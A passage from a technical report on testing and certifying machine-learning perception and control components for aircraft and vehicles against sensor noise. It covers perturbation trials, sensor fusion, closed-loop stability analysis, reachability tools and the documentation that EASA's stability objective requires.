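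Performance collapsed for both classes under directional blur and extra brightness. Under ordinary blur, the score of the class that started higher fell to around 30% and then levelled off. This class also withstood Gaussian noise slightly better than the other before failing. The consortium suggests that the weaker class may have had too few training examples or dents that are harder to learn.

These severities are far beyond ordinary camera noise. The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rose in steps of 0.1, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in the earlier camera example. The directional blur grew by 10 pixels per step, so from the fifth step it was at least as long as most dents are wide (40 to 50 pixels). The trials therefore provide little evidence about the sensor noise that EASA's stability objective, LM-12, covers. The consortium carried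 them out under the robustness objective, LM-13.

For LM-12, the consortium used proofs instead. Its tool analysed 48 images and showed that every detection stayed stable when nearby pixels changed by up to one brightness level out of 256, or about 0.004. For larger changes, the calculated limits were too wide to be useful. The proofs therefore cover only changes smaller than typical camera noise, while the noise trials cover only noise above that level. The proofs and trials also tested different networks, because the consortium replaced one of the network's internal functions to speed up the proofs.

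Results were clearer for a smaller network that classifies 32 × 32 pixel images by whether they show a crater, to help a spacecraft land. When every pixel could change by up to one level, the more precise of two methods proved the network stable for 1,212 of 1,312 images. With changes of up to two levels, it proved stability for only 157. It neither proved nor disproved stability for the remaining images.

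The consortium also modelled the bright streaks that radiation leaves on an image. A streak affects few pixels, so the tool could prove stability for half the images even when those pixels could take any value from black to white. The success rate differed by class, at 68% for one and 25% for the other.

In another trial, the consortium sped up 3,595 air traffic control recordings and measured how well two speech recognisers transcribed them. Both remained fairly accurate until the recordings were about 25% shorter. However, even at normal speed, one recogniser got about 90% of the words wrong, against a target of 10%, in recordings of German, Swiss German and Swiss French speakers. These recordings came from a separate data set, so accent may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the speed test on familiar recordings did not reveal this failure.

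The consortium argues that LM-12 is "almost directly satisfied" for its collision-avoidance networks because they consist of linear pieces. This is too generous, because the function relu(1,000x) also consists of linear pieces and multiplies noise by 1,000 for positive x.

### Combining cameras and lidar

Many automated vehicles use a network that combines camera and lidar data to estimate the position and size of nearby objects. Researchers have benchmarked such detectors under artificial disturbances since at least 2023, when a benchmark of common corruptions in autonomous driving that *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites was published. A widely used test, nuScenes-C, adds simulated weather, sensor noise, motion blur and distorted objects to recorded drives.

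*MambaFusion* (2026) reports results for a new detector under 20 of these disturbances, and *DepthFusion* (2025) tests another on the same benchmark. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), where 100 is perfect. The table's scores for two older detectors, BEVFusion and TransFusion, are calculated from the leads that *MambaFusion* reports over them.

| Detector | Undisturbed | Average with disturbances | Loss |
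|---|---|---|---|
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 68.5 | 6.4 |
| DepthFusion-light | 69.8 | 63.1 | 6.7 |
| BEVFusion | not given | 61.3 | not given |
| TransFusion | not given | 58.8 | not given |

The newer detectors score higher under disturbance but are not necessarily less sensitive to it. MambaFusion leads DepthFusion-light by 5.4 points with disturbances and by 5.1 without. If the two evaluations used the same disturbances, nearly all of MambaFusion's lead under disturbance comes from better performance on clean data.

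The averages also hide large differences between disturbances. DepthFusion-light lost 6.7 points on average but less than 3 under weather and object disturbances, so it must have lost more than 6.7 under some of the others. MambaFusion kept at least 99% of its score when the disturbance removed or corrupted part of the spatial data, but it trailed an earlier detector in snow. *MambaFusion* attributes this to snow degrading both sensors.

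*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) is less optimistic about combining sensors, and reports that existing methods deteriorate substantially when camera or lidar data are missing, corrupted or noisy. The results are compatible, because combining sensors can either reduce an error or spread it. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each measure a distance with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Their average has an error of 0.10 / √2 = 0.071 m. If the lidar's error grows to 0.50 m and the weights stay equal, the error of the average becomes

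½√(0.10² + 0.50²) = 0.255 m,

which is much worse than the camera alone. If the system instead adjusts the weights to the new noise level, the error is 0.098 m, slightly better than the camera alone. The benefit depends on recognising that the lidar has become less accurate.

Combining two sensors cannot remove an error they share, even with the right weights. If the two errors have equal size σ and correlation ρ, the error of the average is σ√((1 + ρ)/2). At ρ = 0.8, combining the sensors reduces an error of 0.10 m only to 0.095 m. Snow and fog can cause such correlation.

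Whether combining sensors appears to work can depend on which sensors the test corrupts. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) includes tests that corrupt all six cameras while the lidar stays clean, and the reverse. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also applies snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at the same severity. An applicant whose ODD includes snow needs the combined test, because a test with one clean sensor would overstate the benefit of combining them.

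### Inertial sensors and bias

Inertial odometry estimates movement by adding up the accelerations and rotations that an IMU measures. It has only a few input channels, but small errors accumulate quickly. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. At b = 0.01 m/s², this is 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The position error from white noise grows more slowly, in proportion to t^1.5, because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

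*Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) lists sensor drift and sensitivity to bias among the main limitations of using an IMU alone. Several research groups have trained networks to correct the bias. *LBDU-VIO* (2026) adds such a network to a filter that combines a camera with an IMU. In tests that included periods without usable images, the correction reduced the mean position error from 0.249 m to 0.158 m (37%), with the filter's noise settings unchanged. The correction also reduced orientation drift in a separate test without the filter, on three recorded sequences.

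This result supports correcting the bias, but it comes from a comparison of two systems on the same sensor data, not a stability test. It does not show how the position error would change if the bias doubled. To measure that, a tester would add known biases to the recordings in steps, as Brandt and colleagues' sensor-fault benchmark does for other estimators, and report the results for each type of motion separately.

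A learned correction also needs data about the true motion. *PLATO* (2026) notes that most systems estimate IMU bias during operation, but need sensors that observe the surroundings to correct it reliably. *Learned IMU Bias Prediction for Invariant Visual Inertial Odometry* (Altawaitan, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict the bias from earlier IMU readings. It reports good results in real experiments, even when the camera provided no information for long periods. Such a network could still fail if temperature or wear changed the bias in ways its training data didn't cover.

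### Does Gaussian noise stand in for other disturbances?

Gaussian noise was the most harmful disturbance in the runway test, but it is not a safe substitute for the others because its rank depends on the chosen severities. Small Gaussian noise caused errors in 31.9% of images, fewer than medium frosted blur at 38.6%. A detector that passed a mild noise test could therefore still fail when its lens was dirty.

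Another of Dario and colleagues' monitors measures an image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejects images unlike those in the training data. It rejected every image in which Gaussian noise caused an error, but only 16% of the images with errors under medium frosted blur. An applicant who tested the monitor with Gaussian noise alone would greatly overestimate the protection it provides.

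The monitor's perfect result also came with many unnecessary rejections. Under small Gaussian noise, it rejected 99.8% of all images, although the detector handled about two-thirds of them correctly. If a real camera produced that much noise in ordinary use, the landing system would almost never be available.

These results don't show how the detector behaves in real fog or with a real dirty lens. The original test set included real footage, but Dario and colleagues left that footage out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. Agnihotri and colleagues showed in their comparison of street scenes that performance in synthetic fog can poorly predict performance in real fog.

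### Training with noise

Developers often add noise to the training data to make a network less sensitive to it. The effect is easiest to see in a linear estimator that multiplies 50 altimeter readings by weights w₁ to w₅₀ and adds the results. If the developer adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, the average squared error in training becomes

(squared error without noise) + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅₀²).

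Training reduces the second term by spreading the weight evenly over the readings. For an aircraft at a constant height, equal weights of 1/50 reduce independent noise by a factor of about 7, but a bias still passes through in full. In this case, training with noise helps only against errors that resemble the noise used.

Adding biases to the training data would not solve the problem either, because an estimator that receives only altimeter readings cannot distinguish a bias of 0.20 m from a height difference of 0.20 m. It needs another source of information, such as a second sensor.

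Adding too much noise during training also reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose an estimator uses a single reading, the heights in the training data have a standard deviation of 15 m, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 m. The gain that minimises the training error is 15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9. At a height 20 m from the average, the estimate would then be wrong by 2 m even for a perfect reading. If the developer instead added noise of 0.10 m, the altimeter's real noise level, the error would be less than a millimetre.

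Such training can also help against disturbances it did not use. In the image classification experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on worst-case perturbations protected networks against random noise better than training on random noise did, though it reduced accuracy on clean images. An applicant who claims a wider benefit still has to test for it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) shows what such a test could look like. The study examines how training with fog affects networks that detect small drones, including their performance in clear weather. Its protocol measures performance at ten fog levels and repeats three of them under different light conditions. It also runs the baseline network on uniform fog, to separate the effect of the fog's density from that of its pattern in the image. Without controls like these, a network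 that had learned only the pattern of one simulation could appear to have learned to detect drones in fog generally.

### What a filter can remove

Most machines do not use each estimate on its own. A filter combines it with earlier ones, and a simple version for the height example is

new output = 0.9 × previous output + 0.1 × new estimate.

With ten estimates per second, this filter has the following effects.

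| Error | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (standard deviation) | 0.10 m | 0.023 m |
| Error with a correlation time of 10 s (standard deviation) | 0.10 m | 0.096 m |
| Constant bias | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Delay during a descent at 2 m/s | 0 m | 1.8 m |

The filter removes most of the independent noise but almost none of the slow error and none of the bias. It also adds a delay of 0.9 seconds, which in a descent at 2 m/s produces an error of 1.8 m, more than twice the 0.80 m tolerance. A stability test of the network alone would not detect this.

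A Kalman filter avoids most of the delay by predicting the next height from the vertical speed, and weights each new estimate by its expected error. But the prediction introduces its own errors. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights, a bias of 0.1 m/s in the vertical speed would shift the estimated height by 0.09 m.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a landing system that passes its camera-based position estimates to an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems. Standard Kalman filters assume that errors in successive measurements are independent. Given 100 estimates of a fixed position, each with an expected error of 20 m, the filter would calculate a combined error of 2 m. If haze made the network misplace the runway corners in the same way in every image, the real error could still be 20 m, ten times what the filter calculated.

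Additional checks can catch some of these errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation that compares redundant measurements and rejects faulty results. The adapted method can detect when the estimated position of one runway corner disagrees with the rest, but it may miss an error that shifts them all consistently.

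*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) addresses undetected faults by calculating probabilistic limits, called protection levels, on the error in the aircraft's position and orientation. These limits depend on the distance to the runway, the number of redundant measurements and the expected pixel errors. If the expected pixel errors came from clear-weather images, the limits could be too small in haze, so an applicant would have to check the limits separately for each visibility band in the ODD.

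## What happens when a controller acts on noisy measurements?

In a closed loop, noise in one measurement also affects the next, so a limit on how far noise can shift a single command does not determine how far the machine will stray. That depends on the controller's gain, delays and how the machine responds.

### A loop with one state

Let x be a machine's distance in metres from where it should be, and u a commanded speed in metres per second. The controller updates its command ten times a second:

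x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t), with u(t) = −k(x(t) + v(t)).

Here k is the controller's gain and v is sensor noise of at most 0.5 m in either direction. Combining the two equations gives

x(t+1) = (1 − 0.1k)x(t) − 0.1k·v(t).

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by 1 − 0.1k and adds at most 0.05k. If the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, the largest long-run deviation B therefore satisfies B = |1 − 0.1k|B + 0.05k.

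| Gain k | Multiplier | Largest shift in one command | Long-run bound on deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 15 | −0.5 | 7.5 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 19 | −0.9 | 9.5 m/s | 9.5 m |
| 20 | −1 | 10 m/s | None |

Raising the gain k from 10 to 15 increases the shift in the command by half but triples the bound on the machine's deviation. A tolerance of 10 m/s on the command would pass all four controllers, including the one with k = 20, whose deviation grows by 1 m per step when the noise changes sign at every step.

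Above k = 10, every correction overshoots, and the worst noise changes sign at every step, in time with the overshoot. A constant bias is much less harmful. At any stable gain, the machine settles where the sensor reads zero, so a bias of 0.5 m shifts it by 0.5 m. A tester who applied only a bias would see no long-run difference between k = 10 and k = 19. With independent random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 m, the machine's deviation has a standard deviation of 0.29 m at k = 10 and 1.26 m at k = 19.

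Delay lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. If each reading arrives one step (0.1 s) late, the loop loses stability at k = 10 instead of 20. With a delay of two steps, the limit falls to about 6.2. At k = 5, the loop remains stable with a one-step delay, but the bound on the deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.83 m. An inference model that produced the same outputs as the trained model but took 0.1 s longer to run could therefore destabilise the machine.

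### Input-to-state stability

Control engineers call a loop input-to-state stable if its deviation never exceeds the sum of two terms:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |v|).

The first term depends on the starting deviation and fades with time. The second term depends on the noise and is zero when there is none. In the example, the bound at k = 15 is 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + 3 × (largest |v|), and at k = 19 the factor multiplying the noise rises from 3 to 19.

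Engineers usually prove this property with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a pendulum. The function must fall at every step when the deviation is large compared with the noise. For k = 15, |x| itself can serve as the Lyapunov function. Each step halves |x| and adds at most 1.5|v|, so |x| falls whenever it exceeds 3|v|.

The resulting bound holds for any length of time and any pattern of noise within the limit. The proof requires a model of how the machine moves, or data with known limits on what happens between the samples. No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear machine with a neural controller, and checking a candidate requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

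*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) trains a network to serve as the Lyapunov function, using data from a system whose equations are unknown, and gives a condition under which the result holds beyond the samples. "Incremental" means that the bound applies to the difference between two runs, so it is the closest closed-loop counterpart to LM-12's comparison of two outputs. One demonstration compares a motor's currents under slightly different supply voltages. The paper leaves the design of neural controllers with this property to later work.

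### The small-gain condition

The small-gain condition applies to a loop divided into two connected parts. If the product of their gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop.

Suppose that a network imitates the controller with k = 10, and that its command differs from the correct one by at most g times the reading. The deviation then satisfies

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.1g|x(t)| + (1 + 0.1g)|v(t)|.

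The loop gain is 0.1g, so the loop is stable if g is below 10. At g = 2, where the network's command is always within 20% of the intended one, the long-run bound is 1.2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.75 m. The bound holds for any network within those limits, however irregular.

The method needs only a limit on each part's gain, so it can handle large networks if a tool can calculate a tight enough limit. Its weakness is that it ignores the direction and timing of the signals. If an engineer instead split the example into the machine and the whole controller, the method could not prove stability at any gain, although the loop is stable for every k between 0 and 20. The machine on its own has infinite gain because a constant command moves it further and further away.

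### Quadratic constraints

Quadratic constraints keep more information about the network than a single gain. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, enclose each neuron's function between two straight lines. For an input between −0.6 and 0.6, for example, the function tanh lies between lines with slopes of 0.895 and 1. If φ is the neuron's output for input z, and the slopes are α and β, then

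(φ − αz)(βz − φ) ≥ 0.

A solver then looks for a matrix P such that the Lyapunov function xᵀPx falls at every step for all neuron outputs that satisfy these inequalities. Finding one proves that the machine returns to its target from any starting state inside an ellipsoid.

Yin and colleagues' first theorem assumes a linear machine whose behaviour does not change over time. The second allows delays, unmodelled dynamics, actuator limits and some nonlinearities, if the engineer can describe each by a similar inequality. They applied it to an inverted pendulum with two state variables and to a car's steering with four. Both controllers had two layers of 32 neurons. The car travelled at 28 m/s on a straight road, with a steering limit of 30° and an uncertain actuator.

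Adding inequalities that link each neuron's behaviour at successive steps enlarged the car's ellipsoid, raising the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. Volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the ellipsoid became about 1.9 times as large. The added inequalities require an extra state for each of the 64 neurons, so P grows from 4 rows to at least 68, which limits the size of network the method can handle.

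Neither theorem includes sensor noise that continues throughout the run. The car result shows that the vehicle returns to its lane after starting off-centre, but not how far off-centre a noisy lane sensor would keep pushing it. To cover such noise, an applicant would have to add a noise term to the inequality and derive an input-to-state stability bound.

The approach remains in use. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives similar certificates for networks whose internal values are found by solving an equation instead of computed layer by layer. Its certificates cover every starting state, not just those in an ellipsoid, but they are for a controller without constant offsets. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that such constraints make the analysis conservative, so a failed proof does not show that a loop is unstable.

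### Closed-loop reachability

Reachability analysis is a way to work out which states a machine could reach within a limited time, starting from anywhere in a given set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes exact calculation as intractable for nonlinear machines with neural controllers, so tools calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the machine is safe for the period covered.

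*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between using CROWN to enclose the commands the network could output and calculating where the machine could go while each command stays constant. To include sensor noise, a tester enlarges the set of readings in the first step and leaves the set of true states unchanged.

Bounding the command and the next deviation separately can give limits that are much too loose. Suppose that the deviation in the example starts within 1 m and k = 15. The reading is then within 1.5 m and the command within 22.5 m/s. Adding the ranges puts the next deviation within 3.25 m, but the correct limit is 1.25 m. After two time steps, the loose limit is 8.9 m and the correct one is 1.4 m. As in interval propagation, the loose calculation combines values that cannot occur together, so good tools keep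 track of how the command depends on the state.

Noise also widens the sets that tools have to handle. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that common tools can fail on these wider sets because they approximate smooth functions by Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near the centre of a set but can diverge towards its edges. In one example, the Taylor enclosure was 3 × 10⁷ times the true width. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole set, gave an enclosure 1.3 times the true width.

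The yearly ARCH-COMP competition shows the typical problem size. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which five tools were run on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons must avoid a collision for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes. Each car's initial speed can be anywhere in a 0.2 m/s range. The networks receive the machine's true state, so the benchmarks do not test tolerance to sensor noise. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes another round with four tools and 12 benchmarks.

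Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differences in the 2025 results on two benchmarks to the tools' timing assumptions. One tool, immrax, treated the controller as updating continuously, whereas the others held each command until the next update. An applicant should check that their tool uses the real machine's update rate and delay.

### A taxiing aircraft

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes sensor errors directly in its analysis. The method works backwards from failure. At each point on a grid of states, it calculates how close the machine could come to failure if every error were as harmful as the limits allow. If that margin is positive, the machine is safe when it starts from that point.

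Lin and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, where straying 10 m from the runway centreline counts as failure. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on images from the X-Plane flight simulator and chose limits that covered a given share of those errors.

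With limits covering up to 99.68% of the errors, an aircraft that started on the centreline stayed on the runway for the full 20 seconds. With 99.7% coverage, the original controller could fail, but others with different gains remained safe. Too high a gain on the sideways distance made the aircraft over-correct and leave the runway, as the one-state example would suggest. Too high a gain on heading let it drift off while its estimates showed it as aligned.

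The 99.68% is the chance that the error on a single image stays within the limits, not the chance that a whole run is safe. Suppose that the camera delivers ten images a second and the errors are independent. A 20-second run then has 200 images, and the chance that at least one error exceeds the limits is 1 − 0.9968²⁰⁰, or 47%. One such error might do no harm, but the proof does not cover that run. The proof does, however, allow for the most harmful errors at every moment, and real errors would rarely be that harmful. The limits describe errors on simulated images and would need checking on real ones.

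Each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor, using a grid with 101 values for each of three state variables, or about a million points. Six variables at the same resolution would need about 10¹² points, so the method in this form suits only machines with few state variables.

### Learned controllers in flight and in simulation

Reinforcement learning often produces controllers with too much gain. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on a noise-free problem almost identical to the one-state example. The ideal controller cancels the whole error in one step, as k = 10 does. The trained controllers instead tended to switch between strong commands in opposite directions and oscillated around the target.

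Their remedy, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖.

Here π(s) is the controller's command in state s, and λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty discourages abrupt changes in the command from one step to the next. The second, in effect a local stability test during training, discourages differences between the commands for the current state and a nearby state s̄, which is chosen at random with a spread based on the expected measurement noise.

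Mysore and colleagues flew the controllers on a quadrotor, where they had to match the rotation rates a pilot commanded. They compared the controllers with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, and with PID, a classical formula based on the tracking error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The oscillation score gives more weight to faster changes in the motor commands.

| Controller | Mean tracking error | Mean current | Oscillation score (× 10³) |
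|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A | 4.3 |
| First penalty only | 7.82°/s | 7.59 A | 1.10 |
| Second penalty only | 14.85°/s | 4.59 A | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28°/s | 4.86 A | 0.16 |

On average, the CAPS controllers used 79% less current than the Neuroflight controller, but their tracking error was 79% higher. The comparison is biased towards Neuroflight because its figures come from the best controller its developers had trained, whereas the CAPS figures are averages over ten controllers. All ten were flyable, unlike most of the Neuroflight controllers.

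The controllers oscillated much more in flight than in simulation. With only the first penalty, the score was 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 in flight, about 20 times higher. With CAPS, it rose from 0.021 to 0.16. Mysore and colleagues relied on the drone's own sensor noise and did not vary it, so the flights did not measure how much noise the controllers could tolerate.

Lin and colleagues varied the position and heading errors of a simulated rover moving at 1 m/s in the dark. For every second without headlights, the limit on the position error grew by 0.1 m in each direction and the limit on the heading error grew by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1°. Switching the headlights on reset both errors to zero. The researchers compared a conventional planning controller with a network trained to imitate it. The region from which a collision was possible was consistently larger for the network, partly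 because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the calculated limits on its commands were loose. The network also needed the headlights slightly earlier to stay safe.

### Does smoothing cost responsiveness?

The one-state example shows when smoothing has a drawback. The table assumes no delay and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The last column shows how far the machine trails a target moving at 2 m/s.

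| Gain k | Steps to remove 90% of an error | Noise in position | Noise in command | Lag behind target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.033 m | 0.21 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 5 | 4 | 0.058 m | 0.58 m/s | 0.40 m |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.20 m |
| 15 | 4 | 0.17 m | 3.0 m/s | 0.13 m |

Lowering the gain from 15 to 10 more than halves the noise in the command and also removes errors faster, because the controller stops overshooting. The only drawback is a slightly longer lag. Lowering the gain from 10 to 5 again more than halves the command noise, but the controller becomes slower and the lag doubles. Smoothing can therefore have almost no downside when a controller is over-aggressive, but it makes a well-tuned controller noticeably less responsive.

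Published results fit this pattern. On a standard pendulum task, three of the four learning algorithms scored worse with CAPS, and Mysore and colleagues attribute such losses to slower movement towards the goal. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that CAPS could suppress useful changes in the command as well as oscillation. The paper's alternative, Grad-CAPS, is designed to remove zigzags while allowing steady changes. In two tracking tests, Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 and −14.2, against −18.6 and −20.7 for CAPS, where values closer to zero are better. Its commands fluctuated as much as those of CAPS in the first test and about twice as much in the second. The first test suggests that some of the performance loss with CAPS comes from the choice of penalty, not from smoothness itself.

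Filtering the command after training is riskier. Suppose an engineer adds the earlier filter, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, to the controller with k = 10. An error that used to disappear in one step now oscillates about once every two seconds and takes more than four seconds to shrink to a tenth of its original size. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained controller in their simple problem, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. A developer who needs a filter should include it in the loop during both design and testing.

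### Designing a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test runs the controller and machine together, on hardware or in simulation, with noise in every reading. The noise should include biases, independent errors and errors correlated over time, because which kind is worst depends on the loop. In the confidence calculations described earlier, each run counts as one sample, however many readings it contains.

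The runs must be long enough for deviations to build up. Under the worst alternating noise, the deviation after one second is 6.2 m with k = 19 and 10 m with k = 20, so both controllers look bad in a similar way. After ten seconds, the deviation has levelled off near 9.5 m with k = 19 but has reached 100 m with k = 20.

Some runs should start at the boundaries of the ODD, where the machine may have little room to recover. For example, suppose a machine tends to move away from its target, following x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1u(t), and its actuator is limited to 10 m/s. Once the deviation exceeds 10 m, even the full command cannot stop it from growing. Noise that pushes the machine from 9.8 to 10.1 m then causes a permanent loss of control, although the same push near the target would be easy to correct. For the height controller of a small aircraft, a comparable start would be the fastest permitted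 descent close to the ground.

The simulation must also include limits on how far and how fast the actuator can move, and every delay between sensor and actuator. Without limits, the worst noise at k = 19 would produce commands of 190 m/s, which no real machine could follow. No single measure captures every kind of failure, so testers should record several.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
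| Peak deviation | Largest distance from the required path during the run |
| Tracking error | Root mean square distance from the required path |
| Constraint violations | Number and total duration of periods outside a limit, such as the runway edge |
| Oscillation | Reversals of the command per second, or a frequency-weighted score |
| Actuator activity | Sum of all changes in the command, and the share of time spent at its limit |
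| Recovery time | Time taken to return to tolerance after a disturbance |

Running each case with and without noise, from the same start and in the same wind, isolates the effect of the noise. The difference between the runs can be misleading when the controller has several good options. If a rover passes an obstacle on the left with noise and on the right without it, the paths differ greatly but both are safe. Testers should therefore also score each run against the requirements.

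Testing with random noise alone may miss dangerous cases. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the rover's planning controller from each grid state, with errors drawn uniformly from the permitted range. These runs missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes AdaStress, a NASA tool that searches simulations for the most likely path to a failure.

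If the machine has a monitor that can switch to a backup controller, the tests should include both. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) includes such run-time protection among the strategies it assessed for aircraft. Noise can trigger the monitor unnecessarily or make it switch back and forth between controllers, so testers should count the switches and check that the backup controller can recover from the state in which it takes over.

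## How should the results be documented?

A test record should be detailed enough for another team to repeat the tests and for a reviewer to challenge the conclusion. EASA's stability objective, LM-12, requires applicants to document their tests but does not prescribe a format, so applicants have to assemble one from several sources.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* places data sets and data-processing tools under configuration management, so the developer identifies, versions and archives them. The University of York's method for building a safety argument, described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021), requires both test results and a log of the test strategy. For ships, Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) list what to record about data and the people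 responsible. NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024) defines evidence as products of the development work accompanied by verifiable statements.

### What belongs in the record

In the table, "synthesis" marks items that follow from the limits of sampling, search and proof instead of from one of these documents.

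| Item | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, tolerance and hazard | Shows what a violation could do to the aircraft | EASA for the tolerance, Hawkins and colleagues for the link to the hazard |
| Versions of the model, data and ODD | Identifies what the results apply to | EASA for model and data, synthesis for the ODD |
| Perturbation model and its source | Lets a reviewer compare the noise with the real sensor | Synthesis; EASA asks only for a representative level |
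| ODD cells and excluded combinations | Shows which conditions nobody tested | Hawkins and colleagues for coverage, synthesis for exclusions |
| Methods, tools and settings | Lets another team repeat the tests | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Random seeds and solver time limits | Makes the repeat exact and explains undecided cases | Synthesis |
| Counts for each cell, including undecided cases | Prevents an average from hiding a bad cell | Synthesis |
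| Every failure and the decision on it | Stops failures from disappearing | EASA, Hawkins and colleagues |
| Roles, conflicts of interest and approvals | Shows who was independent and who is accountable | Bureau Veritas for roles and conflicts, synthesis for approvals |
| Changes that void the record | Prevents reuse of outdated results | Bureau Veritas for general triggers, synthesis for noise tests |

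A reviewer can judge a tolerance only by tracing it to a hazard. Suppose the aircraft using the height estimator stops its motors when the estimated height falls to 0.10 m, and its landing gear can withstand a fall from 1.20 m. An estimate more than 1.10 m too low would stop the motors dangerously early. If the network may be wrong by up to 0.30 m on clean readings, the tolerance for additional error from noise is 0.80 m.

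A version number is useful only if it identifies exactly one file. Testers can ensure this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one of the network's weights changes the hash. The noise generator needs a version number and a hash too, because a small programming change could halve the noise.

A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers. A second team can check the first team's work by running the test with the same seed and software, which should produce the same samples and counts. The second team should then repeat the test with a new seed, because the conclusion should not depend on one particular set of random numbers.

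A solver can reach its time limit before it proves or disproves stability. Suppose a tool divides a cell over grass into 4,000 boxes, proves 3,952 of them stable and times out on the other 48 after 60 seconds each. A report of "no violations found" would be true but would omit that 1.2% of the boxes have no proof. The record should give all three counts: 3,952 proved, none disproved and 48 undecided. The tester can then split the undecided boxes further or rely on a sampling claim for that cell.

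Raw counts are better than percentages alone because a reader can check them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental system that brakes a car to avoid pedestrians, reports 2,972 missed pedestrians within 50 m in one table and 2,927 in another for the same test. Detections and misses must add up to the same total, 87,012, with or without SMIRK's input filter, and only 2,927 gives that total.

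### A completed row

The row below covers the cell with heights of 0–5 m, pitches of 5–10° and standing water. The entries are invented, and they assume that the altimeter was twice as noisy over water as over grass during calibration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Altimeter error shifts the estimate by more than 0.80 m in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples |
| Hazard | The motors stop too early and the aircraft falls |
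| Versions | Inference model 2.3, test data 5, ODD 1.4, each with its hash |
| Perturbation model | Bias spread evenly from −0.20 to 0.20 m, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 m, rounding to 0.05 m; new values for every sample |
| Source of the noise figures | Three calibration sessions over water with two altimeters |
| Excluded combinations | Descent faster than 1 m/s, which the control software prevents except in gusts |
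| Method | Random sampling with a new reference input each time; seed 40817; test program 1.9 |
| Plan | 6,576 samples, no violations allowed |
| Result | 3 violations, a rate of 0.00046; largest shift 0.88 m |
| 95% upper limit on the rate | 0.0012 for this cell alone, 0.0019 for claims about all 36 cells together |
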